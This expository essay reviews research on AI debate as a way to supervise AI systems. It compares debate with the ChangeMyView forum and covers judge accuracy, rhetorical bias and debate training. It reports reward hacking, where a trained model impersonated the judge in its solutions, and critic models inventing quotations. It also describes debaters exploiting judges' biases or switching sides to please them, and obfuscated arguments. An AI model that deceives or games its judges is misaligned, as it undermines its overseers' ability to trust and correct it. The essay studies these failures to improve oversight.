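Testing models as judges on new threads would reduce the risk that they remember the threads, but a researcher couldn't be sure that a person wrote the winning reply. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that nobody on CMV noticed the Zurich accounts. Others may be running similar accounts undetected. Threads from before 2016 were certainly written by people, but models have had the most chances to see them.

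## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and how it differs from the forum

AI training also uses judges. A person or a model rates a system's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more common. This works only while the judge can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, which gets harder as AI systems come to know more than their supervisors. AI debate is a proposed solution in which a second AI system argues against the first before the judge decides.

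### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they were at OpenAI. People can show an AI how to do some tasks. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, they can only recognise success. On the hardest tasks, an AI's answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI could point it out, the first could reply that the criticism is mistaken, and the two could continue until the disagreement comes down to something a person can check.

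In the simplest version, two systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. For example, if someone asks where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The person doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place, but if both systems are skilled and chose their strongest points, this one line of argument is evidence of how the others would have gone.

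The verdict then becomes the training reward, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as AI systems have done in chess and Go. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so another model can learn to predict them and judge most debates. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running a debate, because the model should have learned to give answers it could defend.

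The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because a good opponent will expose a false answer. Otherwise, the same training could make an AI very good at lying.

Which of these happens depends partly on the judge, so Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the field needs people who study human reasoning as well as programmers. They expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Judges who correct a bias once someone points it out could reach better answers than they would alone. But if a judge welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice, the debater who supplies it would be rewarded. Irving and Askell also suggest that debate may fail unless the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this only an intuition.

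In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson believed the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised it.

### Why a short debate might be enough

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from the theory of computation. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can check whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to check every number. A debater claims there are 80,000, but the correct answer is 78,498.

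The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The two counts have to add up to 80,000, so at least one must be wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks the debater to split it again. After about 20 splits, one number is left, and the debater has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number.

In general, let H be the check that the judge can carry out. A single system can persuade the judge by finding a statement x that passes the check. With a critic, x has to pass whatever the critic says in reply:

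there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(question, x, y) = yes

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

The proof requires perfect play, a judge who makes no mistakes on the final check, and a question that divides neatly into parts. The question of whether hit artists are bad musicians doesn't divide that way. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, and that a debate that follows only one may give the wrong result.

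Their only completed experiment used images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the program chose the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer along the way.

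### A poster is not a judge

CMV looks like a ready-made record of debates, but it differs from AI debate in several ways.

| | CMV | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The person who holds the view | A judge with no stake in the answer |
| Who argues | Any number of challengers against one poster | Two equally capable systems, usually one for each answer |
| Correct answer | Usually none on record | Known in experiments, unknown in the intended use |
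| Decision | No deltas, one or several | One winner |
| Consequence | The challenger's delta total rises | The verdict trains the debaters |

A challenger on CMV has to change a view that the poster has already defended in writing, while judges in debate experiments often start undecided. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges initially gave each answer a 45–55% chance of being correct. Proposing a milder version of the poster's view may help win a delta, but it is little use with a judge who hasn't formed a view.

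The forum also lacks two evenly matched sides, since its rules leave the poster to do most of the defending. In this respect, a CMV exchange is closer to consultancy, the comparison condition that Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a position similar to the judge's.

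Beating consultancy doesn't show that debate is better than asking a reliable model, though, because unlike a good chatbot, the adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time. Someone who believed an adviser who was right 90% of the time would do better than the judges in most debate experiments. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how judges' expectations affect AI supervision, notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark.

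A debate judge has to pick a winner, and guessing is right half the time. On the forum, a reply may go without a delta only because the poster paid it little attention. Guessing which reply in a matched pair earned the delta is also right half the time, but the poster never had to choose between the two. The more important difference is that both replies in a pair argue against the same view, so comparing them shows which way of attacking a view works better, while a debate judge has to decide which of two opposing answers is right.

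The forum's records can therefore show what persuades people but not whether true arguments persuade them more than false ones. Suppose adding a concrete example makes true and false arguments more convincing by the same amount. Arguments with examples would earn more deltas on CMV, but a judge who heard examples from both sides would be no better at picking the side that was right. To learn whether debate works, researchers need to measure how much better an honest debater does than an equally skilled dishonest one, which they can do only on questions whose answers they know.

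### When truth has an advantage

Research on group reasoning gives some grounds for optimism. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. On their account, people readily accept weak reasons for their own opinions but judge other people's reasons more strictly. If so, someone reasoning alone will often go wrong, and a group whose members disagree can do much better.

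Their favourite evidence includes a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most choose A and 4, or A alone. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to students in 1998, about 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

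On some problems, someone who has the answer can explain it in a sentence, and the others can see that it is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such problems demonstrable. This requires that the group agree on what counts as correct and have enough information, and that the members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when they hear it. On questions of taste or value, groups tend to follow the majority instead.

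Some CMV posts contain mistakes that can be proven, such as misunderstanding how DNA tests work. But many posts are about values, and the poster and challenger may not agree on what would settle the question. Success on Wason's puzzle is therefore a poor guide to how often people on the forum are persuaded of the truth.

It may not be a good guide to AI debate either, because the students had no reason to mislead one another, whereas training rewards an AI debater for misleading the judge whenever that works. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper on a rival method of supervision, asked whether truth would keep its advantage on questions that are hard to fact-check, or against debaters more skilled at deception.

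*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific problem, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a practical amount of time. In the example of the primes, the honest side can always tell which half of the count is wrong. If it knew only that the total was wrong, it couldn't lead the judge to the error, and the dishonest side could get a draw. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate will make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

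They also describe what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate as evidence that an AI system is safe. Human judges must reward correct answers reliably enough, and the systems must not hold back good arguments during training. Their plan covers AI research questions and excludes value judgements, so most of what people argue about on CMV would fall outside it.

It is also unclear what counts as a lie when a question has no settled answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated both sides, and were more persuasive to an AI judge when they defended their stated beliefs. However, when another model compared the arguments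 directly, it rated those that went against the debater's stated belief as better. Defending a stated belief may therefore help a debater win, but not by making its arguments look better.

### The first experiments with known answers

Michael and colleagues tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations from it. Most of the debaters were on New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the debater, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

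*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. The researchers also made the AI debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating many arguments and picking those that a model rated highest. This raised AI judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy.

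A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. In consultancy, half the consultants argue for the right answer and half for the wrong one, so:

accuracy = ½ × (share who accept a right answer + share who reject a wrong one)

If consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, and judges accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy is 75%. A more persuasive consultant might raise those figures to 95% and 70%. Accuracy would then fall to 62.5%, because judges already accepted most of the right answers, so most of the additional wins would be for wrong ones. If a consultant always won, accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

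In debate, both sides become more persuasive, so what matters is the gap between them. Khan and colleagues measured it with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If the honest side is rated d points higher, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point advantage gives the honest side a 64% chance of winning, and raising both sides' ratings by 200 points doesn't change that chance. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive, which is why accuracy rose.

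The experimental design favoured truth in some ways. The questions had clear answers that readers with unlimited time had agreed on, and a program marked which quotations really came from the story, so the honest side could point to evidence the judge knew was genuine. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others included tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate on these tasks was little better than having the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

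### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI safety via debate* raised the worry that a judge who already believes a false answer might not give it up, whatever the other side argues. Judges who haven't read the story being debated have no opinion about it to overcome.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Among sceptics, it rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after a debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy. The difference between the sceptics' two gains could be due to chance, so debate had a clear advantage over consultancy only for people with mainstream beliefs.

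Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as 3D-printed organs and nuclear fusion. They asked people about a general claim, for example whether anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two narrower statements. The correct one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. Someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist will naturally prefer the second.

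Each participant then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words a turn, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. Afterwards, they chose again between the same two statements. The results below are numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
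| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). After debate, people who started with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as those who started with the right one. After consultancy, the two groups were about equally likely to switch, as one would expect if a consultant can defend a false statement as well as a true one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

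More people changed their answer after consultancy (34 of 80) than after debate (23 of 92). Consultancy would look like the better method if we simply counted changed minds, as CMV does.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group began below 50%, perhaps partly by bad luck, and people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% when asked again. Guessing can't explain the whole result, because it wouldn't make wrong answers so much less stable than right ones. A better estimate includes another 232 participants, who read the same kind of debate and answered individually before discussing the question with others. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points.

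The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. Chance could explain the difference between the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8%. The two groups' improvements differ by 19 points, but the margin of error is about 17.

Prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Among judges who started with the wrong general belief, the share choosing the correct specific statement rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong. Among those who started with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. These judges were less committed than CMV posters, since the topics were unfamiliar and their average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100. A judge with a firmly held false belief might be much harder to correct.

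Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. A separate group read a debate about one statement, then judged a different statement on the same subject. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak.

One rule may have made the false side easier to beat. Debaters had to argue consistently with the general claim, so the one defending the false statement about US policy also had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. The opponent could refute that by mentioning Concorde. The United States did fund a supersonic airliner and cancel it in 1971, and a dishonest debater who could build on that fact might have been harder to expose. Irving and Askell stress that an experiment has to test the best dishonest strategy,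 because trained debaters will look for it.

### When the judge is another model

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges that score lower than the debater on standard benchmarks. The results below are for judges that the researchers hadn't told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
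| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and might make them less certain. Gemma, a much smaller model, ended up doing about as well as guessing, perhaps because it couldn't identify which of two fluent arguments was sound.

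The researchers also instructed models to hold false general beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in that role rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong reasons, so the results may reflect how each model balanced those instructions more than how persuadable it was.

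Debate probably helps most when it gives judges information they lack but can evaluate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly concluded in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic's arguments improve a judge's decisions only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is more often the case when the judge is a person reading about unfamiliar science than when it is a model that has already learned the facts.

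### Training with the verdicts

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions, but the original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's decisions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with maths problems. One copy of a model, called Alice, solves a problem, and another, called Bob, criticises the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If it votes "correct" six times, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

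They compared this with training Alice alone. Alice first became better at maths, then learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. That peak compares with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice directly on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

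This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, but it gives less reason to expect the truth to win easily. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice. Bob improved only slowly, even though another test showed that it could learn to recognise correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge's decisions more reliable and restored Alice's accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge.

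Maths also suits debate unusually well because its answers can be shown to be correct, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive errors may be much harder to detect on subjective questions. Even in maths, they had to limit Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate.

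## How far style sways the judges of AI debates

Bob's success with longer criticisms suggests that a verdict may depend on how each side argues as well as on which side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much style sways human judges. They changed how one side of a debate argued while keeping the facts of the case almost the same.

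### Altered debates about detective stories

The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Both could use only facts from the story. Four of the 68 debates were ordinary versions, one for each story. In the other 64, the researchers altered one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement: preferring longer arguments, being impressed by technical language, overlooking faulty reasoning, and relying too much on whatever information came first. They altered the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half.

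Each of 369 people read one debate, without reading the story, and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. They earned a small bonus if they were right. The researchers excluded another 31 people, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that wasn't in the preregistered plan.

Altering one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges were otherwise evenly split, the altered side would get 58.6% of the verdicts. This matches the raw count, in which 174 of the 297 people who read an altered debate chose the altered side.

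The estimates for the four kinds of alteration ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. Only about 75 people saw each kind, so the interval for length was wide, from −0.8 to 22.3. Together the alterations had an effect, but the study can't show which ones contributed to it.

Liu and colleagues also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. Six language models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and ordinary differences in style probably matter less. But training a debater selects rhetoric in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins. Debates chosen for their effect on models also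 swayed people, which suggests that people and models share some weaknesses.

The design may also have made the effect larger, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and the opponent's replies still answered the originals. An opponent who saw the new versions could have told the judge that a conclusion didn't follow, or that the technical terms added nothing. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but in their debates the opponent had no chance to respond to the rewritten speeches.

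The effect may also depend on which speaker's arguments are altered. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share fell to 49.7% when the researchers altered the second speaker's arguments. When they altered the first speaker's instead, it was 66.9%, so the changes didn't seem to help that speaker. The statistical model behind the 8.6 points assumes that altering either side has the same effect on the odds. Only 72 people read the ordinary debates, so the difference could be chance, or rhetoric could help the losing side more than the side that is ahead.

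### When style cancels out

Although judges shifted towards the altered side, the published counts imply that they were about as accurate in the altered debates (51.5% of verdicts correct) as in the ordinary ones (51.4%). The counts also imply that judges chose the altered side about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and about 57% when it accused the innocent suspect. The alterations helped true and false accusations by similar amounts, so their effects on accuracy cancelled out.

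The alterations had little accuracy to damage, though, because judges of the ordinary debates did no better than guessing. The effect of style might be smaller where the evidence is clearer. If an alteration always multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.4, it moves an evenly split group of judges by about 8 percentage points, but it moves a group that is 88% accurate, as human judges were in Khan and colleagues' debates, by only 3 or 4.

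The table shows how accuracy would change under this assumption if one or both sides used such rhetoric. In the last row, the rhetoric multiplies the right side's odds by 1.4 but the wrong side's by 2.

| Who uses the rhetoric | Accuracy starting from 60% | Accuracy starting from 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right side | 68% | 91% |
| Only the wrong side | 52% | 84% |
| Both, with equal benefit | 60% | 88% |
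| Both, but the wrong side benefits more | 51% | 84% |

When rhetoric helps both sides equally, the two multipliers cancel, which is more likely in AI debate because the debaters are two copies of the same model. When rhetoric helps the wrong side more, the result is about the same as if only that side had used it. If the debate would otherwise be only 60% accurate, a modest difference is enough to remove nearly all its benefit.

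False answers may benefit more from style than true ones, because an honest debater can rely on the facts while a dishonest one has more need of faulty reasoning and impressive language. But faulty reasoning may be a poor strategy against an opponent who can attack it. When there is no opponent, raters seem to forgive factual errors more readily than poor presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

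The near-equal benefit in the detective debates isn't strong evidence about trained debaters, because the researchers told the models which kind of rhetoric to use. Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, according to research reviewed by Carro and colleagues (2026).

Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a model trained against a program that had learned from human ratings of English-language answers. The raters tended to prefer longer answers, and by the end of training the model's answers were much longer than those the program had learned from. A preference that changes nine verdicts in a hundred could likewise have a large effect on a debater if every round of training rewards the debater for satisfying it.

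### Length on the forum and in debates

On ChangeMyView, the longer root reply in a matched pair wins about 60% of the time. In the detective debates, the estimated effect of length is 11.1 points, which would take the longer side from an even split to 61%. However, length may affect the two kinds of judge for different reasons. A longer reply on the forum may contain the fact or example that the poster needed, whereas both versions of a detective debate drew on the same evidence.

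The longer versions also added a supporting reason, so the estimate for length partly measures the effect of that reason. The estimate's interval also includes zero. For both reasons, it doesn't show that padding alone persuades people. The evidence that presentation matters comes from all four kinds of alteration together.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A one-standard-deviation difference in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This drop would be expected if people valued the information in a longer answer and needed less of it once an answer was reasonably complete. If they simply liked length, extra words should help long answers about as much as short ones.

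A judge's explanation may not show whether style affected the decision. In the debate about a stolen diamond necklace, one side accused the real culprit, citing marks in the carpet, and the other accused a colonel, in an argument the researchers had lengthened. A judge who chose the colonel explained that a baggy suit with large pockets gave "a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". The judge gave a reason from the case, as CMV posters do when they award a delta, but nobody can tell from it whether the extra length made the pockets seem more important.

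### Speaking order and the debater's opinion

Judges in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the culprit's accuser always went first in two stories and always second in the other two. If the culprit was easier to identify in the first pair, the gap would appear even if order made no difference.

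The stories varied widely in difficulty. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% for a story about a missing briefcase to 72% for one about a missing student. This variation doesn't bias the main result, because the researchers altered both sides of every story equally often.

Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments used moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. They ran some debates sequentially, so the second debater could read the first one's latest speech before replying and also had the last word. In these debates, the AI judge favoured the second debater by more than chance in five of the six pairings of models. This result comes from an AI judge, and the finding about people rests on four stories, so it's unclear which position would help in a new debate with human judges.

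The judge's own views may explain why the models in the 2025 experiments were more persuasive when they defended their stated opinions. The judge was also a language model and may well have shared the debaters' views on questions such as whether an official should accept a bribe. On a typical question, it chose the same position in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced these choices. If the judge did share the debaters' views, a debater defending its own opinion would usually be defending the judge's too, and could win more often without arguing better.

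The models also adapted to descriptions of the judge. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's stated opinion and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer, but rarely switched without such a description. Most debate experiments assign the sides, which prevents a debater from choosing the popular answer, but the debater assigned that answer can still benefit from its popularity.

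### Word limits, warnings and swapped order

A word limit is the simplest remedy. It reduces any advantage from length, and Kenton and colleagues needed one for Bob, but there is little evidence about how strict it should be. Carro and colleagues allowed 200 words a turn in their 2025 debates and 100 in their 2026 ones, but didn't compare either limit with a longer one. A strict limit could also remove useful information, as seemed to happen when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted an AI to short messages. A word limit wouldn't address technical language or faulty reasoning.

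Warning judges about rhetoric could help only if they recognised it. In the detective debates, 55% of judges who read an altered debate reported noticing biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate. Distrusting the altered side wouldn't help much, since it was right about half the time. Judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so they may have been readier to find fault with the side they had already rejected.

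Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a checklist directing judges to the evidence, the logic and each side's answers to objections. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nearly all who cited it had read one of the two easier stories. These judges also chose the altered side 69% of the time in debates that had one, so attending to evidence didn't stop the rhetoric from swaying them.

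Swapping the order of the speeches addresses the effect of position more directly. Both debaters must write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's latest speech, because in a sequential debate the second speech answers the first, and swapping them would make the exchange incoherent. A program can then show the speeches in one order to one judge and in the opposite order to another.

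If judges would be right 60% of the time when order didn't matter, and going first multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.5, they would be right 69% of the time when the right side went first and 50% when it went second. Using both orders equally often gives an average of just under 60%. The bias no longer favours either answer overall, but position can still decide a particular verdict. Carro and colleagues swapped the order throughout their 2026 study, so it can't show how much swapping improved the results.

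### Panels of judges

Combining the answers of several judges might average out their individual weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They combined the answers that group members had given without discussing the question, weighting each vote by the person's confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy of any method tried with human judges.

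Most of that improvement came from the debate, and voting made it look larger. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

A majority vote is less accurate than the individual voters when *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is below 50%, and more accurate when *p* is above 50%. Among the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer after the debate and 6.9% switched to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points. If that raised individual accuracy from 46% to 59%, the formula gives an increase in majority-vote accuracy from 44% to 63%. Carro and colleagues found almost exactly that increase in unweighted majority votes, from 43.1% to 62.5%.

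Comparing one judge with three after the same debate is fairer, and on these figures the two extra judges add about four points. Weighting by confidence raised the final figure from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72.

Voting can also magnify the effect of style. If rhetoric gives each of three judges a 58.6% chance of choosing the altered side, a majority will choose it 62.8% of the time. Adding judges helps with mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes a shared bias more likely to decide the result. Weighting votes by confidence could make this worse. In the detective debates, highly confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the altered side. In the 2026 debates, however, the most confident people were more often right, including 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more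 out of 100.

Talking to one another didn't make human judges more accurate either. In Carro and colleagues' discussion groups, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of language models did no better. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven produced no significant gain, and making copies of one model reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In these panels, judges who held the minority view tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different personas, so the variety of models may not be the reason.

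Replacing human judges with models doesn't remove the influence of style either. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of AI judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. AI judges may also have much the same taste as people. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compared ten AI systems, human ratings closely matched the results of a benchmark that uses an AI judge to rate chat answers (a correlation of 0.95). The human ratings had almost no correlation with scores on one mathematics competition (0.10) and a weak negative correlation with scores on another (−0.30). These figures are rough because they come from only ten systems. Still, an AI judge that likes the same answers as people would do little to correct their preferences.

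### Correcting for style after the vote

Another approach is to let style influence the votes and then estimate how much it did. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers, introduced this in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method gives each chatbot a rating and each style feature a weight, and finds the values that best fit all the votes:

log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + weight × (style of A − style of B)

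The published ranking then uses only the ratings. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that this estimates what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. In that analysis, length mattered more than formatting, but *RSI Arena* found that lists and bold text had larger weights than length in 795 later votes. Correcting for style in those votes cut the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated systems from 365 points to 208.

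Each style feature usually has a small effect. In the Compar:IA votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds. If the answers were otherwise evenly matched, these would win 52.6% and 52.0% of the time. The effects add up for a chatbot that always writes in a popular style, and many chatbots have similar ratings, so the full correction moved 36 of 116 by at least ten places.

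It's less clear that the corrected ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with a broad index of chatbots' benchmark performance. The correlation was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for length and language as well. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six narrower benchmarks. None of the drops from correcting for formatting was statistically significant, but there is no sign that this correction brings the ranking closer to ability.

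The likely reason is that style and quality are linked, as in the forum's records. Better chatbots may write more complete and better-organised answers, so a correction for length and formatting can remove some of the quality it is meant to reveal. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emotional tone and similarly warns that positive answers may also be better ones. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and add that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed could separate the two explanations.

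Debate researchers are better placed to make such a correction because they can use questions with known answers. They could measure whether longer speeches help debaters win when they are arguing for the wrong answer, and reduce the reward for length only if they do. But a correction covers only the features that someone has measured, and faulty reasoning is much harder for a program to detect than word counts or bullet points. If training penalised length, a debater could still learn to win with another kind of rhetoric that the correction didn't cover.
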